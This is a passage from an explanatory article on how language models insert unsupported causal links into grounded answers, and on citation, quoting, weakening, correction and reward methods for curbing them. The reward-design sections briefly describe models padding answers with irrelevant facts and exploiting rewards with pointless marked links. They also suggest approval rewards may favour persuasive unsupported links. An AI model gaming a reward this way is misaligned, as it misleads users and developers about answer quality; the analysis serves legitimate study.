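1. The model picks out relevant passages from the documents.
2. It sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence of the answer.
3. It writes each sentence from its group, with the earlier sentences in view.

The passages in a group become the sentence's citation. Slobodkin and colleagues compared this method with ALCE's, in which the model cites whole documents as it writes. They used Gemini for both.

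| Task and method | Sentences fully supported | Time to check the text | Helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, evidence first | 94.4% | 35 seconds | 4.5 |
| Questions, ALCE | 87.6% | 59 seconds | 4.7 |
| Summaries, evidence first | 79.9% | 22 seconds | Not rated |
| Summaries, ALCE | 89.3% | 47 seconds | Not rated |

The method saves a lot of checking time, but the third step can still produce unsupported links. If the second step groups the server log's record of the crash with the status page's record of the outage, the model has to fit both into one sentence, and "because" is an easy way to join them. Slobodkin and colleagues found that the writing step sometimes added information beyond the chosen passages. About 42% of the 109 sentences that raters marked as unsupported were partly supported, and the missing details were often close by in the source. That is reassuring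 when the missing detail is a date, but the source might not state a missing link anywhere.

Seeing the earlier sentences made about 30% of sentences more cohesive, including 7% that used connecting words better. The study didn't check whether the sources supported those connections. Slobodkin and colleagues also describe an older approach, SEMQA, in which a model copies facts word for word from the source and writes only the text between them, including the links.

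A developer could require the model to choose a passage for each link as well, and to put two facts in separate sentences when no passage relates them. This idea is untested, and it would increase the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the method uses. *LAQuer* (2025) points out that the method already uses more tokens than ordinary writing.

### Restating facts during the reasoning

*REFACT* (Jin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trains models to quote facts from their sources inside their chain of thought, at the points where the facts are needed. Two small Qwen3 models first learned to imitate examples written by a larger model, Gemini 3.1. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for using the right format, giving the right final answer, quoting the source accurately, and quoting enough to answer the question.

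On a set of questions about long documents, the smaller model's F1 rose from 53.0 to 55.3, while its reasoning shrank from 969 tokens to 401. It also relied less on memory when a document contradicted what it had learned in training, giving the remembered answer to 11.6% of one-step questions, down from 17.1%. This could help with links that a model writes from memory, but Jin and colleagues didn't measure links.

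None of the four rewards checks what the model infers from a quotation. The instructions for Gemini required a connecting phrase after every quoted fact, such as "which tells me" or "this confirms", so the training examples always included an inference, whether or not it was sound. The reward for sufficient quotations comes closest to a check, but it relies on another model answering the question from the quotations alone, and that model can supply a missing link itself.

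One of the paper's examples contains an unsupported link. The question asks which body of water is near the birthplace of the footballer George Mills. The model quotes a sentence placing Deptford, where he was born, on the south bank of the Thames. It then writes that this "clearly identifies the River Thames as the primary body of water" there. The quoted sentence doesn't compare the Thames with any other water, and the model goes on to quote that the Ravensbourne runs along Deptford's eastern edge. "River Thames" matches the answer key, so the reward for a correct answer wouldn't penalise the faulty step.

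### Labelling inferences

Some fact-checking systems already make a model state how it got from a quotation to a conclusion. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes one in which the model must name the kind of inference it made, and software accepts only direct and numerical inferences. If no finding passes, the system gives no verdict. Wikipedia similarly allows routine calculations but little other inference.

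*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) includes a prompt for a judge to compare claims in a scientific paper with the paper's results and mark each claim as supported, overstated, contradicted, an interpretation or not covered. Merely repeating an opinion in the paper doesn't count as evidence for it.

A model could attach similar labels to links in its own answers, such as "stated in the source" or "inferred". Neither system tests this, and a model may fail to identify its own inferences. For example, a model that learned in training that Tambora cooled Europe could label that link "stated in the source" because both documents mention the events. A separate checker should therefore compare the labels with the documents.

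### Weakening a doubtful claim

When a model has low confidence in a specific claim, it can often replace it with a vaguer one that it has more confidence in. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) call this *selective abstraction* in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* The model splits its answer into atomic claims and rates its confidence in each. For any claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of weaker versions, each implied by the one before. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" becomes "born in Poland", then "born in Europe". The model keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold and combines the results into a new answer.

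Goren and colleagues compared weakening with deletion by averaging the error rate over different amounts of retained information. Across five models, weakening lowered this average by 21% on biographies and 13% on questions from a broader set of subjects.

Each claim must consist of one entity and one piece of information about it, so the method has no separate place for links. The model can also invent links when it recombines the claims. One answer about the 1967 Marburg virus outbreak stated that monkeys had carried the virus and that its name came from Germany. At the strictest threshold, the new version stated that monkeys had served as hosts, "leading researchers to name the pathogen after the German town". The monkeys' role doesn't explain the name, yet the measured error rate fell from 25.9% for the original to 5.6% for the new version.

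The instructions for this last step forbade adding information. Goren and colleagues checked the step and found that about 96% of the chosen claims survived intact. But their check was for lost or altered claims, so it couldn't detect an added link.

The same idea might work on links if the splitter kept them as claims. "The crash caused the outage" could become "The crash contributed to the outage" and then "The outage followed the crash". The recorded times support only the last version. However, the model would have to choose by comparing each version with the sources, because its confidence in a link is a poor guide to whether two particular documents support it.

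### Revising a finished answer

A developer can also correct an answer after the model writes it. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses FactReasoner to find claims in the answer that are false or that it can't verify. A second model receives those claims with the relevant evidence and rewrites the answer. The process repeats until the answer reaches a target score or stops improving.

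They tested it on explanations, half from a Reddit forum and half written by a model told to include errors. Average factual precision rose from 0.71 to 0.92 across four models. This may overstate the improvement, because FactReasoner both guided the revisions and scored them. People who reviewed 30 of the corrected answers found that 67.4% of the false claims had become correct, but 27.7% of the true claims had not been preserved.

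FactCorrector uses FactReasoner's graph, which doesn't cover the links that an answer asserts. It can check a link only if the splitter lists it as a claim. Otherwise, the second model receives no signal that the link needs attention. The rewriting could also delete an unverified reason but keep the "therefore" that followed it, though the study didn't test for this.

Checking every link this way would take many model calls, roughly one for each pairing of a claim with a passage. An answer with 20 claims and 60 passages would need about 1,200 calls per round.

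### Whether models repair bad links unaided

Models may repair some links if a user just asks for a better answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in 500 answers to hard questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic. In one version of each answer, they reversed a cause and its effect, for example by saying that raising interest rates led to inflation rather than the reverse. In another, they changed a name, number or similar detail. Two models then revised the answers, either with no hint of an error or with a short message giving the correction.

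| Model and help | Reversed causes repaired | Swapped details repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no help | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given the correction | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, no help | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, given the correction | 78.9% | 83.1% |

Without help, both models repaired slightly more of the reversed causes than of the wrong details, but either difference could be due to chance. The study therefore gives no evidence that bad links are harder for models to repair. However, its bad links were false, and a model could often recognise them from general knowledge or by working through the problem. The study didn't include plausible links that are missing from the sources, which would be a harder test.

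Vague feedback may not help a model repair its links. In a smaller test with about 100 answers of each kind, telling Gemini only that the answer was wrong lowered its repair rate for reversed causes from 84.8% to 79.6%, though the drop could be chance. A message that pointed out the problem without giving the solution raised the rate to 91.1%. A checker that flags an answer should also identify the link that failed.

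Developers also need a reliable way to tell whether a repair worked. Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined 205 cases, across all their error types, where Gemini fixed the error only when given the correction. A stronger Gemini model preferred the revision that fixed the error over the one that didn't only 54.6% of the time. Asking whether a particular link now has support should work better than asking which answer is better overall.

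### Training on facts

Training could make these repairs less necessary, but the usual rewards give little weight to links. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a model with a reward based on VeriScore's claims:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × J.

Here T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number of those claims that have support. J is 1 if another model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses the weights λ and μ.

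Suppose an answer has 20 supported facts and the splitter drops its links. The first term is 20/21 whether the links are sound, false or absent, so it can't teach the model to write better ones. If the splitter keeps a link, and the link has a probability p of passing the check, adding it raises the expected value of the first term only when

p > F ÷ (T + 1).

In this example, the reward favours including a link only if it has more than a 95% chance of passing. It therefore favours leaving out a link that is 90% likely to pass, even if the answer needs it. This follows from the formula, but Chen and colleagues didn't test how training changed the links.

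They did measure other side effects. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. "Preferred" is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Training | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | n/a |
| Imitating the model's most precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
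| Reward for precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Reward for precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Reward for precision and J | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Imitation made the answers less detailed. Rewarding precision alone made them more detailed, but the added facts were often less relevant. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then filled the answer with correct facts about immigration law.

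Other developers have tried to limit such side effects. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds rewards for readability and format, and a penalty for excessive length. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives credit for accuracy only if every claim has support. Under that rule, an answer with 20 true facts and one false link gets no credit for accuracy, provided the splitter lists the link. But a single doubtful link puts all that credit at risk, so the rule probably encourages models to leave links out. A search found no study of claim-level rewards that measured links separately.

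### Training on approval

A reward based on people's approval favours links that raters accept, so a plausible unsupported link gets the same reward as a sound one if raters can't tell them apart. The model that Wen and colleagues trained made subtler causal errors, but flaws in the experiment limit what it can show about ordinary training.

The term J in Chen and colleagues' reward could have a similar effect, because the judge compares whole answers and may rate neat explanations higher. Combining the two kinds of reward might therefore produce answers with accurate facts and persuasive but unsupported links. This is conjecture, and testing it would require counting factual errors and unsupported links before and after training.

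A reward could instead score links directly. Suppose a link stated as fact earns 1 if the sources support it and loses c if they don't, a link marked as an inference earns m, and a missing link earns nothing. If p is the probability that the sources support the link, stating it as fact earns more on average than marking it when

p > (m + c) ÷ (1 + c).

With c = 3 and m = 0.2, the model should state a link as fact only when it is more than 80% likely to have support. This reward is also untested. A model could exploit it by adding dozens of pointless marked links, so a marked link should earn credit only if it helps answer the question.

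### What an answer loses without its links

Someone who asks why a company missed its sales target wants to know the cause. A list of six accurately dated events could have perfect factual precision without answering the question.

Caution can remove nearly all the detail from an answer, as an example from Goren and colleagues shows. When asked what social media would look like in 2035, a model first described three kinds of platform in detail. At the strictest threshold, its whole answer was "Users will meet online, where they will interact with software systems created by technology."

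At more moderate settings, caution often made answers more useful. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 100 pairs of answers and preferred the weakened version in 58, the original in 21 and neither in 21. For answers by GPT-5.2, however, it preferred the weakened version in only 3 of 20 pairs and the original in 12. Goren and colleagues suggest that in many of those 12 pairs, weakening removed detail without noticeably improving accuracy. Stronger models may therefore gain less from blanket caution.

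Marking a link keeps more of an answer's value than removing it. An engineer who reads that the crash may have caused the outage has a hypothesis to test. If the answer only lists the two events, the engineer may infer the same cause without any warning that the sources don't establish it. Removing a link makes more sense when the answer doesn't need it, as with an aside about why the company chose its database.

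The main objection is that readers may ignore the marks. General warnings had a limited effect in Nahar and colleagues' first study of fabrications and in Harris's study of advertisements. Neither study tested marks on individual links, which might work better because they show the reader where to look. But readers may stop noticing a mark that appears in every paragraph, and they may assume that someone has verified any unmarked link. Another model could drop the mark when it summarises the answer, much as ChatGPT-4o presented an association between healthy habits and diabetes as causal.

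An evaluator could test whether marking a link works by giving different people the same report with the link stated as fact, marked as an inference, or removed. A day later, everyone would say what caused the outage and how sure they were. If people given the marked version were as sure that the crash caused the outage as people given the version that stated it as fact, the mark would have failed.
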